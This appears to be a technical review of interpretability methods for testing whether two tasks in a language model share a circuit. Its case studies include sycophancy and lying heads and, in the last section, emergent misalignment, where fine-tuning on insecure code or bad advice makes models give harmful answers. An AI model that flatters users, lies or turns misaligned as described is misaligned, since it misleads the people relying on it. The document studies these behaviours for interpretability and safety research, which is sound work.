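| Model | Top heads in common | Mean cosine within a head | Cosine in the stream | Chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 15 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11 of 19 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 of 34 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
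| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 of 32 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 | 16 of 40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30 of 51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The cosine between the two tasks' directions in the residual stream is a poor guide to the proportion of top heads the tasks share. Qwen2.5 1.5B has the highest cosine, but Qwen3 8B has a larger proportion of its top heads in common between the tasks. The stream also sums the heads' outputs, so its cosine can miss differences in what a single head writes for each task. In five of the six models, at least one of the 20 most important heads wrote in partly opposite directions for the two tasks.

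Pandey then used path patching, which replaces what one head passes to another head or to the output and measures the effect on the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of 275 of these connections, or edges, on sycophancy and on factual lying correlated at 0.993. For 216 edges shared by sycophancy and both kinds of lying, the correlations were 0.973 to 0.996. The correlations in Phi-4 were 0.988 to 0.995, and patching from the shared heads restored 90 to 102% of the difference between the original and altered runs in all three tasks.

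These correlations are strong evidence that the edges have similar relative effects across tasks, but weaker evidence about the circuits as a whole, because the three-way comparison leaves out edges that the tasks do not share. In Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy and instructed lying shared 6 of their top 15 heads, only one more than sycophancy shared with a control task that required no judgement of correctness.

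Results from patching one head at a time also varied more between models. Sycophancy and factual lying shared 10 of their 15 most influential heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama is the closest to a case where mostly different heads produce similar directions, with a cosine of 0.44 between the two. But that cosine is only slightly above the chance threshold, and patching measures a head's influence on the answer rather than how much it writes along the direction.

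In the best-known result, Pandey ablated the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B by setting their outputs to zero. The model then agreed with false claims 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions only moved from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control the model's deference to the user, not its factual knowledge.

The same result complicates the claim of a shared circuit, because one task depended on the heads and the other did not. In Qwen3 8B, ablating the shared heads reduced sycophancy by 61 points instead of increasing it, so the heads affect sycophancy in both models but have different roles.

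By contrast, the opinion agreement direction had an absolute cosine below 0.14 with the factual directions. This is the best available example of two distinct tasks with overlapping components and a measured cosine near zero. The extent of the overlap varies widely between models, though. In Gemma 2 2B it was 51 times the level expected by chance, but this was only four heads, about as many as sycophancy shared with the control task. These four may simply be heads that write a lot in any comparison. The overlap was larger in Qwen3 8B, where all three tasks shared 23 of the top 34 heads.

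### Does this explain earlier findings of low similarity?

Pandey uses these results to reinterpret two earlier studies that found little similarity between truth and sycophancy. Pandey attributes the low cosines in Genadi and colleagues' study to differences in prompt format, and says the new study avoids this problem by using identical templates for both tasks. But the templates are identical only within each task. The question is "Am I correct?" in one task and whether a statement is true or false in the other, so the prompt format still differs between them.

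Pandey argues that Ying and colleagues found poor transfer because trained probes pick up variation specific to their task, while differences of means capture what the tasks share. This can explain low cosines, but not why transfer differed between the two studies. Pandey's sycophancy probes were also trained by logistic regression on the full residual stream, yet they transferred to factual lying with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models.

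The labels are a more likely explanation. Pandey labels a sycophancy prompt as positive if the user's answer is wrong, whether or not the model agrees with it, so a probe can succeed by detecting false claims, as in the factual task. Ying and colleagues instead labelled whether the model gave in. A model could use the same heads to detect false claims in both of Pandey's tasks and still rely on other components to decide whether to give in. Pandey is still right that low cosines do not establish separate mechanisms, but the new measurements do not show that the earlier studies missed a shared one.

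## Does overlap between circuits settle the question?

Overlap between circuits doesn't settle whether two tasks share a mechanism. The circuits can have most of their components in common even when the mechanisms differ, and a shared mechanism is possible even when few connections overlap. Overlap is more direct evidence than the cosine between probe directions because it is measured on the components themselves, but it depends heavily on how researchers select those components and doesn't show what the components do.

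### Where the question comes from

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model has a separate circuit for every task. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model names the recipient in a sentence about giving. In the other, Colored Objects, it reads a description of three objects and names the colour of one.

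Path patching identified the most important attention heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word, and "mover heads" later copy the answer from the prompt to the output. The circuits differ in how the repetition guides the mover heads. In the name task, "inhibition heads" direct the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, other heads direct it towards the object being asked about.

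Overlap can be much lower. The circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shared only four of its 18 components with the colour circuit and three with the name circuit.

### How researchers extract a circuit

Most current methods follow four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in a detail that determines the answer.
2. Score each component or connection by how much the output would change if its activation came from the corrupted prompt.
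3. Keep the components or connections with the highest scores.
4. Give everything outside the circuit its corrupted activations, and check whether the model still behaves as it did on the clean prompt.

Patching each connection separately is slow, since even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of all of them at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is:

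score = (z′ − z)·g

Here z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The estimate fails if the gradient is nearly zero at the clean prompt but larger elsewhere. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore uses a method called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

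The last step measures faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

If the full model prefers the correct name by 3 logits, the corrupted run by 0 and the circuit by 2.7, faithfulness is 0.9.

Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP-IG were often more faithful than those from the simpler method, although both had high overlap with reference circuits. They conclude that overlap "is no substitute for measuring faithfulness". A circuit can have high overlap and still fail because one edge is missing. If information passes through a chain of ten edges, a circuit with only nine of them can't deliver it.

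### How much overlap arises by chance?

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items in both circuits by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For two circuits with n items each and X in common, this is X/(2n − X), as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) notes. If both circuits are random selections from N items, they have n²/N items in common on average. For a model with 400 heads:

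| Heads in each circuit | Expected number in common | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (2.5%) | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 40 (10%) | 4 | 0.05 |
| 120 (30%) | 36 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.18 is therefore unremarkable for the largest circuits. For the smallest, it means three heads in common, which would happen by chance about one time in 800.

Real circuits almost always overlap more than random ones. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared circuits before and after instruction tuning. In 95% of random cases, the overlap was at most about 0.05 (one shared head) for ten heads and about zero for 50 edges. The real overlaps were far higher. But this random baseline assumes that every component is equally likely to enter a circuit, when some components matter for almost everything a model does and some layers matter more than others. In the study of sycophancy and lying, Pandey accounted for differences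 between layers by also drawing random heads layer by layer.

### Components that every task needs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLP layers. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its 1,000 prompts.

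With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, about ten times the chance value. Even unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions overlapped heavily. Li and Subramani then ablated the circuits by setting their components' outputs to zero. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Ablating a circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, so the circuits did matter, but they also mattered for other tasks.

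Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP layers made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. This raises the overlap expected by chance. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 23, but the model has only 26 MLP layers. Two sets of 23 chosen at random from those 26 layers would have an overlap of about 0.79.

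An MLP layer in both circuits also may not do the same thing for both tasks. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and ablating a layer removes all of them. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two sets of questions from the same science benchmark.

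That low overlap isn't good evidence of separate mechanisms either, because the neurons also varied between prompts for the same task. With EAP-IG, a task's neuron circuit typically covered only 4% of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 89% for heads and MLP layers. Besides chance, researchers therefore need to measure overlap with an unrelated task, to see how much comes from general-purpose components. They also need the overlap between repeated extractions for one task, to see how much is achievable.

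Using the same extraction method for both tasks can also raise the overlap. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

### Ties between equally scored heads

Even the rule for breaking ties can produce a high overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a normal model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They chose the top ten heads in each model by counting how many of the circuit's connections involved each head.

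The top-ten lists had an overlap of 0.67 on problems that both models solved. But many heads had equal counts, and the program broke the ties in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were the same.

In the extreme case where all 1,024 heads in each model had the same score, choosing ten in numerical order would select the same heads in both models, for an overlap of 1. Choosing at random would give about 0.005. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties at the cutoff, and its overlap between heads was 0.006, close to chance.

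This experiment compares two models rather than two tasks, but ties can affect any two top-ten lists in the same way. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their extraction method, tie-breaking rule and random baseline.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Overlap can also be misleadingly low. Makou, Niu and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and the model has to predict D. The task stayed the same across five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. Using three datasets per condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

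The extraction method removed edges one at a time if doing so hardly changed the output. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different conditions had an average edge overlap of only 0.37, but circuits from the same condition had an overlap of 0.39 when they came from different datasets. The low overlap between conditions is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

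Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that differed did different work:

1. Take the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions as a common core.
2. Add the edges found only in one condition's circuit, and measure how much accuracy improves on that condition.
3. Measure how much the same edges improve accuracy on the other four conditions.
4. Divide the average improvement on the other conditions by the improvement on the edges' own condition.

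A ratio near 1 means the edges help with any words, while a ratio near 0 means they are specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by 73 on the others, for a ratio of 0.97. The same number of random edges added about one point. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

Redundancy can explain why a circuit-finding algorithm returns many different circuits for one mechanism. If either of two routes can carry the information, removing one hardly changes the output, so the algorithm discards it. The other route is then essential and stays in the circuit. Small differences in the data can determine which route the algorithm keeps.

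To check that their test could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where a cue determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablations in six models confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The edge overlap between the two circuits was 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from circuit size alone, and the transfer ratio was about zero.

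The main result compares versions of one task that use different words, so it doesn't show how often different tasks with low overlap share a mechanism. The circuits also combine all token positions, which could hide differences in where the model does the computation.

Two circuits can contain the same components but rely on different connections, so comparing whole components instead of edges would have hidden the differences between these circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the common core edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping every outgoing connection from the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

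Two tasks can share heads even when their most important heads differ. When Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their analysis in GPT-2 XL, none of the top ten heads for the name task were among the top ten for the colour task, but five of the name-task heads played the same role in both tasks. Larger models have more possible routes to an answer, so the same heads are less likely to rank highest in both tasks.

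### Circuits that transfer in only one direction

A more direct test is to run one task with the other task's circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject. For 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, they extracted each variant's circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges, and measured its faithfulness on the other variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

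| Result | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap was lowest when neither circuit transferred, but it didn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer. All three median overlaps were far above the 0.03 expected for random sets of this size. The totals mostly reflect one task, entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. The model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

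One-way transfer can mean that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. Rai and colleagues point out that one-way transfer can also occur between distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. The shared part may be enough for one variant but not the other.

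Circuit size can produce the same pattern. Makou and colleagues found that in Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were larger and had 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words had 72% accuracy on rarer ones. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing circuits of equal size. But their criterion for failure depends on sampling noise, so some of the 86 one-way results may reflect small shortfalls.

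These studies also make it hard to say how much overlap indicates a shared mechanism. Copying circuits with an overlap of 0.37 implemented the same mechanism, while pairs of variants with a median overlap of 0.45 failed to transfer in either direction. The models and extraction methods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Within one study, *Circuit Compositions* (2024), circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting strings overlapped more than most other pairs but performed worse on one another's tasks.

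Extracting one circuit from both tasks together doesn't avoid the problem, because it can combine two mechanisms into one faithful circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B and obtained a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits extracted from each task separately had failed on each other's tasks, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges were in both separate circuits, while 70% were in just one of them.

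### The same head can do different work

Overlap measures also don't capture what a head outputs. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. It looks for heads whose output, when converted into words, names the task. For questions about capital cities, for instance, some heads produce "cities" rather than the name of a city.

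Across 17 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average. The criterion was fairly loose, because a head qualified if just one of its top ten words matched in at least 10% of the prompts. But it did depend on content, since a head counted as shared only if it wrote words about the task for both kinds of prompt. Earlier work on a different kind of task representation found mostly separate heads for instructions and examples, so the answer depends on which heads researchers look for.

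Yang and colleagues warn that a head used in two tasks may not function the same way in both. Head 25 in layer 16 writes "cities" when the question is about a capital, but "companies" when it is about who makes a product. An overlap count would include this head as one shared component. Whether it is the same mechanism in both tasks depends on the level of description, because the head writes the required type of answer in both, but the type differs.

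A head can also be active in a task without contributing to the answer. The inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues found in the name task were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and their effect was slightly harmful. When the researchers forced these heads, and another that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to focus on the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

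The increase is partly unsurprising, because the intervention gave the model information about which colours were wrong. The mover heads' response is more informative, because they attended less to the wrong colours, as we would expect from the name circuit. The connection between the two kinds of head can therefore work the same way in both tasks, even though the model doesn't normally use it well in the colour task.

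## Which tests can show that two tasks share a mechanism?

To show that two tasks share a mechanism, researchers need to change something they identified in one task and predict the effect on the other. A complete case must cover the components that write the shared information, the direction that carries it and the components that read it. The table lists six tests in rough order of strength. Researchers use double dissociation, unlike the others, to look for evidence that the mechanisms are separate.

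| Test | Main control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's direction during task B | Random directions with similar variance | B doesn't depend on the direction | The removal broke B without deleting the information |
| Transplant a value from a run of A into a run of B | A donor with the same value as the recipient | The intervention only does damage | The change works through a route that B doesn't normally use |
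| Train a causal subspace on A and test it on B | Random subspaces and an unrelated task | The direction doesn't control A | Different components write to the subspace |
| Swap the writers | Random heads from the same layers | Different components write the direction | Different components read it |
| Test the readers | Random components from the same layers | Different components read the direction | The circuits differ before the writers or after the readers |
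| Seek a double dissociation | Both tasks under each ablation | One task is simply easier to damage | The tasks use separate parts of a partly shared circuit |

### Removing one task's direction during another task

Researchers compute a direction d of length one from task A. They then run the model on task B and hold the part of each activation along d constant:

h′ = h − (h·d − m)d

Here m is the average of h·d over task B. Using this average instead of zero preserves any constant value that later components rely on. If removing A's direction lowers accuracy on B about as much as removing B's own direction does, B probably depends on something that A's direction captures.

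If removing task A's direction doesn't lower accuracy on task B, the two directions may just not be similar enough. With a cosine of 0.75, the removal leaves the difference between B's classes at √(1 − 0.75²), or 66%, of its original length, which may be enough for the model to answer correctly.

A fall in accuracy after removing d means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing random directions. Activations should vary about as much along these directions as along d, because removing a direction along which they hardly vary changes almost nothing. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and counted how many of their answers to 115 unrelated prompts contained code. Subtracting a model's own direction for this behaviour lowered the count by 21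 to 51. In three of the models, subtracting random or perpendicular directions of the same length changed the count by at most two.

Syed then used a fitted linear map to carry directions from one model into another. In six of twelve pairings, this lowered the count by 13 to 46. Random or perpendicular directions of the same length had comparable effects, so the drop does not by itself show a shared mechanism.

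### Transplanting a value from one task into another

Transplanting the value along d from a run of one task into a run of the other should change the answer in a predictable way, whereas removing the direction can only disrupt a task. Suppose both tasks depend on whether a statement is true. Researchers take the value along d from a run of A with a true statement and insert it into a run of B with a false one. If the tasks encode truth in the same way, the model should answer B as if the statement were true.

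The average value along d can differ between tasks. If false and true statements have values of 8 and 10 in task A but 1 and 3 in task B, even a false statement's value from A looks very true in B. Researchers can avoid this by transplanting the deviation from each task's average, which is −1 for false and +1 for true in both tasks. They also need to transplant from donors with the same truth value as the recipient. If those transplants change the answer too, the model is reacting to the foreign activation rather than to its truth value.

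A failed transplant doesn't rule out similar computations. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) found that direct transplants between two subject domains worked inconsistently. The domains may have used different subspaces for the same structure, so the study learned a mapping between the subspaces from 70% of the data, which improved transfer on the rest. But if a transplanted value works in the second domain only after mapping, later components must read it from a different subspace in each domain, so the result supports a similar computation more than a shared mechanism.

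### Training a causal subspace on one task

A probe direction may not control the output of either task, so transplants along it can fail even when the tasks share a mechanism. Distributed alignment search instead finds a subspace that controls the output in task A. Researchers then keep this subspace fixed and use it to swap values between runs of B. To interpret the result, they can compute a transfer index:

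transfer index = (effect on B − random effect) / (effect on A − random effect)

The index is 0 if the subspace works no better on B than a random subspace of the same size, and 1 if it works as well on B as on A.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used this index to study how models distinguish reality from other contexts. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. They trained subspaces to control which colour a model gives for one kind of context, such as a belief or a hypothetical, and tested them on other kinds. Before the experiment, they set 0.7 as the threshold for a shared mechanism. The average index was 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in three models, but in two of the models the lowest of three training runs fell just below the threshold.

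The raw success rate can be misleading. In one of their tests, swapping along a random direction produced the target colour 58% of the time. Mechanistic Validity's *Cross-Task Overlap*, part of an online guide to testing claims about model mechanisms, treats a success rate above 80% as evidence of a shared encoding. If random directions succeed 58% of the time and the success rate on the original task is 100%, a success rate of 80% corresponds to an index of only 0.52.

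The choice of control task also matters, because random subspaces can't show whether the tasks merely share answer words or sentence structure. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They trained one-dimensional subspaces on some of these constructions and tested them on others. One control task was subject–verb agreement, where the relevant words are about as far apart as in the main tasks. The other used verbs with and without objects, and had the same possible continuations as some of the main tasks. At every position in single-clause sentences, the subspaces transferred significantly better to new constructions than to either control.

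Transfer also weakened when the displaced phrase changed from a person to a thing, even within one construction. Part of a drop in transfer between tasks can therefore come from the choice of words. Researchers can allow for this by also measuring the effect on A with new words.

### Swapping the writers

Two tasks can use the same subspace even if different components write to it in each task. To test for this, researchers measure how much each attention head contributes along the probe direction in task A, then intervene on the heads with the largest contributions while the model performs task B.

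Copying the outputs of attention heads from a run of task A into a run of task B can change B's answer even if those heads normally do nothing in B. Suppose head 1 writes the label in task A and head 2 writes it in task B. In a run of B with label −1, head 1 contributes 0 and head 2 contributes −1. Replacing head 1's output with a +1 from a run of A raises the total from −1 to 0, which may be enough to change the answer.

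A safer first test is to swap the outputs of A's top heads between two runs of B with opposite labels. Head 1 contributes 0 in both runs, so swapping its output has no effect, whereas swapping head 2's output changes the total from −1 to +1. If A's heads matter in B, researchers can then copy those heads' outputs from runs of A into runs of B to test whether the two tasks' signals are interchangeable.

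For comparison, researchers should also swap random sets of heads that match the original set in the number of heads per layer. Even a successful swap doesn't show that the whole circuit is shared, because the heads may pass on information that different earlier components compute in each task.

### Testing the readers

To find which components read a direction in task A, researchers can shift the residual stream along it by the usual difference between classes, changing the input to one later component at a time and leaving the inputs to all others unchanged. The important components are those whose response changes the answer. Researchers can then run task B while holding the value along the direction constant in the inputs to those components only. If performance on B drops about as much as it does when the value is held constant for every component, most of the components that read the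 direction are the same in both tasks.

The comparison needs random components from the same layers and equally large shifts along random directions. Otherwise, a component that is sensitive to any change in its input could appear to respond specifically to this direction.

Even if the same subspace controls the output in two tasks, different components may read it. The subspaces that Steele and colleagues found transferred between contexts, but the heads that wrote the colour to the output overlapped only partly, and the overlap varied between models. Steele and colleagues did not test which heads read the subspace, but these output heads are likely candidates.

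### Looking for a double dissociation

If ablating A's heads damages A but not B, the tasks may still share a mechanism that A depends on more than B does, perhaps because A is harder. A double dissociation also requires that ablating B's heads damages B but not A. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain both results. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* traces this argument to a 1988 book by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, and describes double dissociation as the test of specificity that interpretability researchers most often skip. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* notes that researchers had not reported a formal double dissociation from subject–verb agreement even for the well-known circuit that names the recipient in sentences about giving.

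Opposite patterns of damage don't always mean separate components. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice produced such patterns in small networks without separate modules. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal made a model's language resemble one of two types of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The sets for the two types shared many heads.

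Two uses of the same information can also show a double dissociation. In another experiment by Steele and colleagues, a rule assigned an object to Anna or Ben according to its colour. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the reported colour always did so but never changed the recipient. A subspace trained to change the recipient always did so, and changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. Both answers depended on the same colour word, so the tasks could share every step before the model uses that word.

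The absence of a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks share a mechanism. Li and Subramani showed that ablating the circuit for one task can hurt performance on an unrelated task, because the circuits contain general-purpose components.

### Redundancy, self-repair and unusual activations

Redundancy can make a shared component look specific to one task. Suppose task A relies on head 1, while task B can use either head 1 or head 2. Ablating head 1 damages only A, even if B normally uses it too. To detect this, researchers need to ablate components together as well as separately.

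Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, did this for a transformer with four parallel residual streams. They compared the streams using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. It isn't a cosine between probe directions, but it invites the same inference from similarity to a shared role. For each pair of streams, they set both to zero at one layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid:

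recovery = 1 − (damage with one stream restored) / (damage with both removed)

Streams 1 and 3 had relatively similar representations, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average, compared with 67% for stream 1. The effects of restoring streams 0 and 2 were closer, at 81% and 75%. Peng and colleagues conclude that high similarity does not make streams interchangeable. The experiment tests this only indirectly, because it restored each stream's own activations rather than swapping activations between streams. It does show that later layers can depend on similar streams to different degrees.

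Self-repair can also make a shared head look specific to one task. If the model compensates for the head's ablation only in the other task, for example through backup heads, ablation may do little damage there. To check for this, researchers can ablate the head while holding later components at their original outputs, which measures its direct effect, then let those components respond and see how much of the damage disappears.

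Ablation can also push activations outside their normal range. Any resulting damage may affect both tasks and make separate mechanisms look shared. Replacing a head's output with zero carries the greatest risk. Replacing it with the head's average output usually stays closer to normal, and replacing it with the head's output from another run uses a value the model actually produces. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions.

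Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* reports that the circuit for naming a recipient retains 87% of the full model's performance when researchers set the remaining components to their average values, but less than 50% under other ablation methods. The guide recommends using at least two methods. It also warns that layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so removing one large contribution can make all the others larger for later components unless researchers keep the original scaling.

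### A complete design for two tasks

Consider two tasks that depend on whether a noun is singular or plural:

- **Verb task:** after "The keys near the lamp", the model should prefer "are" to "is".
- **Pronoun task:** after "The keys near the lamp fell, and Sam found", it should prefer "them" to "it".

Suppose the probe directions for singular and plural have a cosine of 0.8 at the last token. There are three possible explanations:

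- **Shared mechanism:** the same heads bring the first noun's number to the last token in both tasks, and the same later components use it.
- **Separate writers:** different heads bring the number to the last token, but they write it along the same direction for the same readers.
- **Shared confound:** in the sentences used to train the probes, both nouns always had the same number, as in "the keys near the lamps". Both probes detect the number of the second noun, and the model works out the two answers separately.

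The test sentences vary the two nouns independently and use words that did not appear in training. Half of the plurals are irregular, such as "children", in case the probes only detect a final "s". In a third task, the model predicts "her" or "him" after sentences such as "The actress near the lamp fell, and Sam found". This task has the same structure as the pronoun task but doesn't depend on number.

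| Test | Shared mechanism | Separate writers | Shared confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the verb probe on pronoun sentences with one singular and one plural noun | Follows the first noun | Follows the first noun | Follows the second noun |
| Remove the verb direction during the pronoun task | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Transplant number from the verb task into the pronoun task | Pronoun changes | Pronoun changes | Little change |
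| Train a subspace on the verb task and test it on the pronoun task | Index near 1 | Index near 1 | Index near 0 |
| Swap the verb task's writers between singular and plural pronoun runs | Pronoun changes | Little change | Little change |
| Hide the direction from the verb task's readers during the pronoun task | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Ablate each task's writers in turn | Each set damages both tasks | Each set damages only its own task | Each set damages only its own task |

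Swapping the writers is the best way to tell a shared mechanism from separate writers. Researchers choose the ten heads that write most along the direction in each task. As a control, they draw 100 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, leaving out the selected heads. Suppose that swapping the pronoun task's own ten heads changes the pronoun in 90% of test pairs, swapping the verb task's ten heads changes it in 72%, and swapping random heads changes it in 10%. The transfer score is:

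(72 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.78

Researchers should fix the threshold before they see any test results. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* is stricter, requiring them to register their prediction before they generate the test data. Here, a reasonable rule would be to claim shared writers only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the score is above 0.7 and swapping the same heads affects the third task no more than swapping random heads does.

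With 400 independent test pairs, sampling error in the 72% gives the score an interval of about 0.72 to 0.83, which passes because all of it is above the 0.7 threshold. With 50 pairs, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.93, which fails. The threshold is a convention, so a score of 0.4 would suggest that the two tasks share some writers rather than prove that the writers are separate.

### Emergent misalignment

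Researchers studying emergent misalignment have moved from finding similar directions to testing the components. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice can have the same effect. Researchers here compare separately fine-tuned copies of one model, not two tasks in a single copy.

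In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions for misalignment in several fine-tuned copies of a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8. A direction from one copy could also suppress misalignment in others.

Copies of one model might have similar directions anyway. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) checked this by measuring how fine-tuning shifted the activations of three copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The similarity between the shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but random changes don't teach a model anything, so copies fine-tuned on harmless advice would be a better baseline.

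Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depends heavily on the format of the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the medical advice as computer code gave a direction whose cosine with the original was only 0.46.

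Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical copy of Olmo increased misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the copy's own direction reduced them to 1.3%. This is evidence against all fine-tuned copies sharing a single misalignment direction. But the comparison did not test removing a random direction, so the increase may not be specific to the insecure-code direction.

In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested which attention heads write to the misalignment direction in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice respectively. It inserted each head's output from a fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream towards that direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 candidate heads,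 the expected number in common would be about 0.001. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, and choosing at random from only the 96 heads in those layers would raise the expected number to about 0.014.

The study then reverted each copy's top five heads to the outputs they had in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After reverting the top five heads | After reverting random heads |
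|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of ten random sets from the same layers. In each row, the first two percentages come from 144 answers each, and the third is an average over the ten random sets. All the answers were to the same nine prompts, which the study allowed for by resampling whole prompts. For the medical copy, the 95% interval for the advantage over random heads was 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points, so the advantage could be very small. Nine prompts are also too few to represent the range of questions on which a model might be misaligned. Each top five included two heads that were not common to all three copies, so the reductions can't be credited to the shared heads alone.

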